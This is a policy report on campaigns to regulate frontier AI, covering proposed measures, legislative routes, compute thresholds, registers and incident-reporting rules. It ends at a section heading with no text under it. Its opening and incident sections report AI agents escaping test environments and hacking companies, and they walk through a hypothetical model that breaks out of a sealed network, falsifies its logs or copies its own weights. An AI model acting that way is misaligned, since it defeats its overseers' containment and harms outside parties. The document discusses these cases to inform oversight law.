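# Lobbying governments to limit AI: the policy measures proposed and how campaigns for them are organised

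## What it means to lobby for limits on AI

Lobbying for limits on AI means trying to persuade governments to monitor or restrict the most capable AI systems by law. Non-profit groups do much of the lobbying, alongside researchers, trade unions and some of the companies that build the systems. Their proposals range from requiring developers to publish a safety plan to permanently banning AI that people could not control.

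Demand for limits on AI grew sharply in 2026. In July an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of voters in November's midterm elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to an NBC exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That figure overstates interest in the safety of the most advanced AI, because it combines AI with data centres, which many voters oppose for their electricity use.

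### Frontier models and the harms at issue

These proposals usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. An influential 2023 paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined them as models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper explained that they are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and the capabilities tend to spread.

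Because danger is hard to measure, most statutes set a threshold based on the computation used to train a model. Duties begin above this compute threshold, which might be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains a model above the threshold. Some laws also set a revenue or spending threshold, so that the heaviest duties fall on the largest firms.

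The proposed limits are mostly meant to prevent catastrophes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US state bills with European rules and company commitments. Every state bill it examined covers three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control over the model itself. The bills typically set the threshold for harm at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

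Many organisations are motivated by more ordinary harms, such as discrimination, lost jobs, fraud and risks to children. A bill designed to prevent billion-dollar disasters does little for someone rejected by a faulty hiring program. These groups often judge a frontier bill by whether it would also cancel state laws that protect workers and consumers. The trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen were among the critics of a June 2026 federal draft that proposed to override some state AI laws (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

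### Lobbying, advocacy and research

Direct lobbying is communicating with lawmakers or officials to influence particular legislation. Grassroots lobbying is urging the public to contact lawmakers about it. When the sponsors of that June draft asked for comments, a group that wrote back asking them to delete the clause on state laws was lobbying directly. If it had run advertisements urging people to phone their representatives about the clause, that would have been grassroots lobbying. US tax law makes a similar distinction for charities, which may spend only a limited share of their money on either kind.

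Wider advocacy tries to change opinion without pressing for a particular bill. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier development, costing at least $1 million and modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Such a campaign becomes grassroots lobbying once it asks the public to call Congress about a named bill.

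Research supplies the policy options. *Frontier AI Regulation*, for example, proposed registration and discussed licensing years before the current federal bills. But a recommendation can make it into a bill without becoming law. In June 2025, a report commissioned by California's governor proposed that independent experts test frontier models. The following month, legislators added to the state's main AI safety bill a duty to retain an outside evaluator, but they removed it before final passage, according to CSIS.

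### How a rule comes about

**In the US Congress**, a member introduces a bill, which goes to the committee in charge of its subject. The committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, the session at which it amends the text and votes. Most bills get no further. The rest must pass both chambers in identical form, ordinarily with 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and then win the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Outsiders have the most influence before a bill is introduced, while sponsors are still drafting it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published their 269-page Great American AI Act as a draft in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven pieces cleared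 the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. One of its sponsors, Scott Peters, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it, in a statement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Sponsors often give such credit, but the clause overriding state law did become narrower between the draft and the bill. After a bill is introduced, outsiders can still testify, suggest amendments or seek to have a measure added to the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. Once a bill becomes law, agencies write detailed rules and usually take public comment.

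**In a US state** the path is similar but often quicker, and campaigners can lobby the governor as well as the legislature. California's Gavin Newsom vetoed a demanding frontier bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry, and signed a lighter one, S.B. 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. By then the bill had lost its original requirement for outside evaluation because of fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Illinois kept such a requirement in its own law, S.B. 315. Experts can also contribute early. The California state senator Josh Becker held a two-day forum with AI specialists while promoting a bill that would make large developers spend a set share of their research on safety, as KALW reported in *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*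 (2026).

In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each amend the text and then agree on a common version in closed negotiations known as trilogues. An outsider can answer the Commission's consultation, brief the member of Parliament who leads work on the bill, or lobby a national ministry. The text can change substantially even late in the process. ChatGPT appeared while the institutions were negotiating the AI Act, enacted in 2024, and they reworked the draft to cover general-purpose models. Companies and civil society groups still had influence after enactment, because they could send comments to the drafters of a separate Code of Practice, which spells out what developers of the riskiest models should do.

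In the United Kingdom, the government controls most of Parliament's time, so a bill without ministers' support rarely passes. A department usually consults on a policy paper first. The bill is then debated and amended in the Commons and the Lords before receiving royal assent, which is a formality. Outsiders can respond to the consultation, give evidence to a select committee, or ask a member of either House to propose an amendment. Amendments often have a better chance in the Lords, where governments usually lack a majority. Ministers may fill in the details later through regulations, which Parliament can reject but almost never amends. This makes the wording of the powers in the original bill unusually important to campaigners.

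### The measures, from lightest to heaviest

Most bills combine several of the measures below. The FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, includes every measure from disclosure to emergency orders except a licence for models.

| Measure | What it requires | What the government learns | What the government can stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes a safety framework, its written plan for severe risks | The developer's own account of its risks and safeguards | No model; it can penalise missing or false statements | California's S.B. 53 |
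| Registration | The developer identifies itself to a regulator | Who is building frontier models | At most, work by developers that fail to register | FRONTIER Act |
| Incident reporting | The developer reports critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model, by a deadline | What has already gone wrong | Nothing directly, though a report can trigger other powers | New York's RAISE Act |
| Audit | Outsiders examine the developer's conduct or safeguards | Whether the developer keeps its commitments, or whether its safeguards are adequate | Nothing, unless a regulator can act on the findings | Illinois's S.B. 315 |
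| Licence | The developer obtains permission before training, using or releasing a model | Evidence about each model before that step | Any model that lacks permission | MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill |
| Emergency order | The developer halts or restricts a model on command | Little that is new | One model, temporarily, if it poses an imminent severe risk | FRONTIER Act |
| Limit on pace | The developer keeps growth in capabilities, or in inputs such as computation, within bounds | How fast models are improving, and how far AI does the research | Development beyond the bounds | SAFE AI Act, a US House draft |
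| Ban | Nobody builds the prohibited kind of system | Only what reports or inspections reveal | The whole category | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill |

This ranking from lighter to heavier measures is rough, because a developer might go for years without receiving an emergency order, whereas a licensing requirement would delay every release. The heavier measures also depend on the lighter ones, because an official who has seen no incident reports or test results has little basis for ordering a shutdown.

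CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. It also found that the "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut a model down fully, had lost support. In July, however, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a federal AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu's office announced in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). The failure of a measure before the summer of 2026 is therefore a weak guide to whether legislatures would reject it now.

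### Who wants what

Supporters of a pause or ban doubt that anyone can make much stronger systems safe in time. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to outlaw superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, argues that Congress is slow and that a pause would give it time to write a good law.

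A larger set of lawmakers and groups would let development continue under binding standards. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Some in this camp also care about the pace of development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Congressman Whitesides, who has a bill on the subject. Labour and civil rights groups overlap with this camp but want other things too. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

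Companies mostly want one national rule that overrides state laws, which is known as preemption. At a December panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a computer industry association, argued that conflicting state definitions and duties burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that even a three-year freeze on state rules is "a lifetime in AI". The third panellist, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested that Congress could match the strongest state protections, which would leave little conflict between state and federal law. The main dispute is then over how strong the national rule is, and companies differ on that. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that a draft bill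 Anthropic circulated in October would have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined compulsory testing, government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

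The most powerful opponent of AI-specific regulation is President Donald Trump, who called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Trump prefers that companies police themselves, but his administration has intervened when a particular model worried it. In June 2026 it used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, then lifted the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Advocates of legislation can therefore argue, without taking any view on catastrophe, that the government already blocks models and that a statute would at least specify when it may do so.

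### The law in December 2026

No US federal statute set binding safety rules for frontier models. A June executive order offered developers a voluntary government review and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, leading companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). California, New York, Illinois and the EU had binding rules.

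Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. (Senator Mark Warner has used the name SAFE AI Act for a different proposal.) Hashim, Irwin and Ford found in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer. Democrats were due to take over both chambers in January with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but they would still need Republican votes to end a Senate debate or override a veto.

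## Choosing which developers and models a rule covers

A bill on frontier AI must define which developers and models it covers. Drafters can base this definition on four things: the computation used to train a model, the money a developer earns or spends, the abilities a model shows in tests, and the purpose people use it for. Most frontier bills combine training computation with company size.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

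The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. In the US, California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure.

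| Law or bill | Status | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California's S.B. 53 | In force | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year, for the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Proposed | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
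| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Proposed | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Above $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Utah's H.B. 286 | Failed in 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP | At least $500 million a year, for the heaviest duties |

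The tiers above come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July. Below them is a basic tier for anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. AI spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, and a company must count its affiliates' revenue and spending. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. These numbers could still change. Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, but the text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

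The spending test addresses a weakness in earlier drafts. The June version of the federal proposal relied on annual revenue of $500 million, a threshold Hendrix expected to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. But a laboratory funded by investors can train an equally powerful model while earning almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act only narrows this gap, because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests to count as large. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion in three years and earned $40 million would stay in the basic tier unless the revenue test were dropped.

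Legislators can also easily raise company thresholds as a concession in negotiations. California legislators raised S.B. 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to soften opposition. Leaving out a size threshold carries a different risk. California's A.B. 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, applies to start-ups and frontier laboratories alike, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) cited this when explaining why the June draft would override the law.

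A bill can use different triggers for different duties. Utah's H.B. 286 added a test for popular chatbots to its computation and revenue tests. A large developer would have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

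### Working out how much computation a model took

The usual estimate is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

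Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, FLOP. That is nine times the EU threshold but just short of the American one. If the developer then used another 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for successful answers, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act would cover this model because it counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, but a law with the same threshold that counted only the original training run would not.

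Many models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only these active parameters should be counted when estimating training compute. If the model above activated 100 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, its original training would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU threshold. An advertised parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a law applies.

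Officials also depend on developers to report these totals honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the UK or the US (under a 2023 executive order that Trump later revoked) had set up an independent technical way to check them.

### Why computation is an unreliable measure of danger

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before starting it, and anyone who does the same calculation will get the same number. But the threshold only works if more training computation reliably produces a more capable model, and that link has weakened.

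The best-known critique is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. Their main example is OpenAI's o1 models, which came out around the time Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train these models to reason before answering. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

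Those models also improved when they had more time to reason. This extra computation happens when somebody uses the model, after training, and the thresholds in force don't include it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a hundredfold gap would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one.

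Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, creates a similar loophole. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens from a stronger model takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether the law covers the smaller model may depend on whether the compute used to generate those tokens also counts. The EU Act's recitals include synthetic data generation in the total, but the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention it.

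Falling costs cause the opposite problem, because the rule comes to cover firms that nobody meant to regulate. In *Hardware-Level Governance*, Ansari estimates that the computation used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that matches the largest models today will be a tenth of the largest models' size by then, 20 months from now. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the bill Anthropic circulated in October, which used a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This is a fair objection to using a low compute threshold alone, but adding a spending threshold would address most of the worry about start-ups.

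Some bills set the model threshold in dollars. S.B. 1047 eventually required a model to exceed $100 million in computing costs as well as 10^26 FLOP, and the AI Kill Switch Act uses the same sum. But the reach of a dollar threshold also changes as computing prices change. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million and the price then halves, a $50 million training run reaches the compute threshold, but a developer can do twice as much training before reaching the dollar threshold. A bill that requires both, as S.B. 1047 did, would not cover the $50 million run, even though the resulting model may be just as dangerous.

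### Counting more, or moving the threshold

One remedy is to count all the computation that goes into a model. The FRONTIER Act does this for training after the initial stage. Counting that training has become more important as its share of the total has grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it once took about 1 per cent, and that observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent by mid-2025.

Cumulative counting works well in the example above, but drafters must decide exactly what to count. They must settle whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier copy, and whether an experiment counts if it fails to improve the model. A model that keeps learning from its users is harder to deal with, because counting everything it does could push almost any popular product over the threshold. And if a covered model produces a far more efficient design, developers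 could use that design to build powerful models below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all these questions can be answered, but they worry that states will answer them differently and that companies will design their training around the answers. Cumulative counting also leaves out the computation done when a model is used.

The other remedy is to let a regulator change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require an official in the Commerce Department to review the thresholds at least every two years, but the official could only raise them, and any increase would take at least 180 days to come into effect. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, because they allow a developer to build a dangerous model with less computation. The official could therefore exempt firms that the law covers needlessly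 but could not extend it to dangerous models that it misses. Campaigners who want the law to keep up with the technology would need to get the word "increase" changed to "adjust".

Two years is also a long time between reviews, because the largest training runs would grow sixteenfold if they doubled every six months. The EU Act lets the Commission amend its threshold but sets no formula for doing so. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance* cites researchers who recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. In California, by contrast, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer from S.B. 53. The state instead has a process for recommending updates, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

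### Testing for capability

Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, so a law could test ability directly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best across a broad set of benchmarks. Lawmakers using this definition don't have to guess which training method will matter next. However, the number of systems it covers can change oddly with the pace of progress. If progress stalls, last year's best model is almost as good as this year's, so very few systems meet the standard, whereas many do after a sudden leap.

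A company also cannot know how its model will rank before building it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect proxies such as computation are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They do not think the choice of threshold greatly affects their own proposals, as long as officials can revise it.

Other drafters have based coverage on dangerous abilities instead of relative performance. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi reviewed a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The bill classed a system as "medium-concern" at 10^24 FLOP, and as "high-concern" if it had at least one capability that could pose major security risks or was at or very near the frontier.

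Ball and Ramakrishnan see a perverse incentive in rules of this sort, because a developer can avoid the legal duties by not testing for the dangerous abilities that trigger them. They add that abilities are hardest to measure during training, when some of the worst risks may appear, and that experts disagree about which results should cause alarm. A law could remove the incentive by requiring every serious developer to run the tests, but it would then need another trigger, such as computation or spending, to identify those developers.

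Capability tests are most useful as a supplement to other thresholds. A model trained on biological data might significantly help someone make a weapon even if it scores badly on general benchmarks and uses little computation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could set several thresholds, including some for particular dangers, and that meeting any one of them would be enough for the law to apply.

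### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would aim the law mainly at developers and secondarily at their models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act's large tier sets the same threshold over three years, so on spending alone it would cover companies that spend about a third as much per year.

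Some supporters of regulating developers rather than individual models compare frontier AI to banking. Regulators watch the bank itself because its failings can make a sound financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs product by product. An AI developer might let a rival government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or use a model internally to trade on financial markets. Two models that are fairly safe separately might also be dangerous together. Rules that apply to one model at a time can miss these risks.

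The approach also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, whether they came from a new model, an update or a new way of connecting existing models. Legislators with no technical training can understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

A developer could try to evade such a law by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience of looking through corporate structures, and that there are so few frontier developers that a sham would stand out. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' money together, but its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting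 mistake, of a kind that outsiders can usefully point out.

A size threshold also gives a company just below it a reason to stay there. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions critics who fear a "regulatory cliff" of this kind in S.B. 53. Dividing a rule into several tiers reduces the obligations added at each threshold.

The more serious objection is that dangerous models may become cheap to build. If a firm with modest spending could build a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, a billion-dollar threshold would miss that firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, which is true but leaves the other firms uncovered. They also allow for a mixture, in which training a large model brings a company under rules that apply to its wider conduct. The FRONTIER Act is close to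 that, and for now the combination looks better than either test alone.

### Regulating only the use

Opponents of rules for developers often argue that the law should instead regulate how people use AI. The same model can draft a poem or reject a loan application, they say, and only the second use calls for legal protection. Regulating use would leave developers free to experiment and let officials concentrate on settings where people get hurt. This is a natural approach to discrimination in hiring or lending. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override state rules on catastrophic risk but leave state rules on the use of AI in place, so campaigners do not have to choose between regulating developers and regulating use.

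Use-based rules can also be burdensome. Texas's H.B. 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and all business users except small ones whenever AI materially affected someone's access to jobs, credit or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A bill limited to final decisions would avoid much of this problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that assessments could be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on a loan or claim.

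The approach has a deeper flaw for frontier risks, because harm can arise before a model has any users. A model might learn to deceive its developer during training, and a customer who later bought access would have little chance of noticing. Thresholds based on popularity have the same flaw. A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly US users, which a laboratory using a powerful model only for its own research would never meet.

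The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a model OpenAI had not released. The act covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast, so it would probably not have applied to that break-in. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, treats a company as a frontier developer from the time it starts training a model above the threshold.

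## Registration, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

Once a law defines which developers it covers, officials need to find out what those developers are doing. They can require companies to register, or to report incidents and publish safety documents. They can also protect employees who disclose what a company leaves out.

In the US, federal officials still depend heavily on AI companies' goodwill. Advocates of regulation told AP that this is risky because AI systems now do more of the development work and reveal less of their reasoning.

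### Registers of companies and models

With even a basic register, officials know whom to contact and whom to sue. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues point out in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that registration is often the first step towards legal action in other industries, because a company must name someone who can receive legal papers on its behalf. They propose that governments also register each frontier model.

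Under the plan, a developer would file an entry before releasing a model to the public. The entry would describe the model's size and architecture, the computation and data used to train it, the security protecting it, and the results of the developer's own tests. The developer would check the entry twice a year. For a family of related models, it would keep full details only for the most capable ones.

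The main penalty for failing to register a model would be lost sales. Businesses could use only registered models, so a bank or hospital would have to check the register before adopting one. An unregistered developer would lose customers even if no official had noticed it. McKernon and colleagues would add fines set as a percentage of turnover. But a laboratory that kept a powerful model for its own research would have no customers to lose, and the plan would not require it to register the model.

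The FRONTIER Act would register companies instead. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This would apply from a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The statement would give the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer would also have to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded one would only have to name majority owners. Developers would have to renew the statement every year, or sooner if they sell a model or the details change. The public could see which companies have filed, but not their contacts.

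This register would cover a company that never releases its models, but would contain no information about the models. The fine for not filing is small, at $10,000 a day or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of the least a large developer could be spending each year, given the bill's $1 billion spending threshold. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which is a more serious threat. A separate clause sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for any violation of the same part of the bill, but it is unclear from the text whether that applies to registration.

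New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 also require large developers to file information about their ownership and business with a state agency and keep it up to date. The June draft of the federal bill did not include this requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but the sponsors added it in July.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of each model within two weeks of the model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computation in advance, so they can give notice before training ends. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. If a developer does not notify the Commission, it can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer.

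In China, providers must file generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public if they could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules exempt models that the public cannot use. The regulator publishes the names of approved services and had listed 302 by the end of 2024. Apps built on these services must display the model's name and filing number. This requirement resembles McKernon and colleagues' idea of making users responsible for checking.

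China's system also supports a common objection to registers, that they grow into licences. Providers must submit a safety assessment with their filing. A technical standard from 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. Officials can decline to list a service that falls short, so the filing works as a licence. EU law also combines registration with licensing for chemicals. Suppliers must register those they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and obtain special authorisation for the most worrying ones.

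McKernon and colleagues reply that their register would not require developers to obtain a licence or meet a safety standard. But if businesses can use only registered models, an official can keep a model off the market by delaying its entry. Drafters can prevent this by making registration take effect when the developer files and giving officials no power to refuse a complete entry. The FRONTIER Act's register comes close to that, since a developer need only file its statement and pay a fee. A later legislature could still add conditions, but only by passing another law.

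### Reporting incidents

In an incident-reporting law, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, because even a 24-hour deadline does not apply to an event that falls outside the definition.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its parameters), or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | $1 million per violation |
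| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's definition | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
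| FRONTIER Act, July text | Unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control, even if nobody is harmed; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, plus state attorneys general who opt in; police in urgent cases | $1 million per violation per day |

Suppose a developer covered by all four laws is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on a sealed network. At noon on Monday, engineers notice that the model has exploited a flaw in the network, reached the internet and left files on an outside server. They shut it down within the hour. The model has not copied its weights, and nobody has been harmed.

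California would not require a report, because its definition covers loss of control only when someone dies or is injured. New York would not require one either, since the Future of Privacy Forum found that the state definitions depend on actual harm. The EU's definition also requires harm, and the AI Act exempts most testing done before a model goes on the market. Only the FRONTIER Act would require a report, which would be due by noon on Thursday. The developer might still dispute this, because the bill does not define "loss of control" and a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it was able to switch off. Campaigners could ask for a definition that expressly includes a model leaving its test environment.

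Small changes to the facts alter the outcome. If the model had falsified its logs to hide the escape, California might require a report within 15 days even though nobody was hurt, but only if the developer accepted that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk and that the test was not designed to provoke it. If the model had copied its own weights to the server, the FRONTIER Act would clearly apply, but California would still require an injury. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

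OpenAI's model broke into an outside company in July, but there is no sign that anyone was physically hurt, so S.B. 53 would probably have required a report only if the model had also deceived OpenAI. If the definition of an incident depends on injury, officials may not learn that a safeguard has failed until someone is hurt. A wider definition would bring in more trivial reports, but so few companies train frontier models that a small office could probably handle them.

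The federal proposal has become stricter on incident reporting. The June draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum compared with the state laws, gave developers 15 days to report and did not cover deceptive models. In the July text, the sponsors cut the deadline to 72 hours and added deception. The 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer could not wait for a full investigation. A developer could still avoid learning those facts by monitoring its models poorly. The bill partly addresses this by requiring large developers to describe how they identify incidents and by letting members of the public report incidents confidentially. However, the Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but is not required to review reports from the public.

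*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force. A developer might then have to report one incident to three governments. California has planned for this in S.B. 53, which lets the state accept a federal report in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

Incident reporting also has some Republican support outside the FRONTIER Act. This may help because, as Hashim and colleagues noted, Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is promoting a separate AI Incident Reporting Act, under which developers would report breaches and incidents to the Commerce Department (Kyler, 2026, *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world*).

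### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

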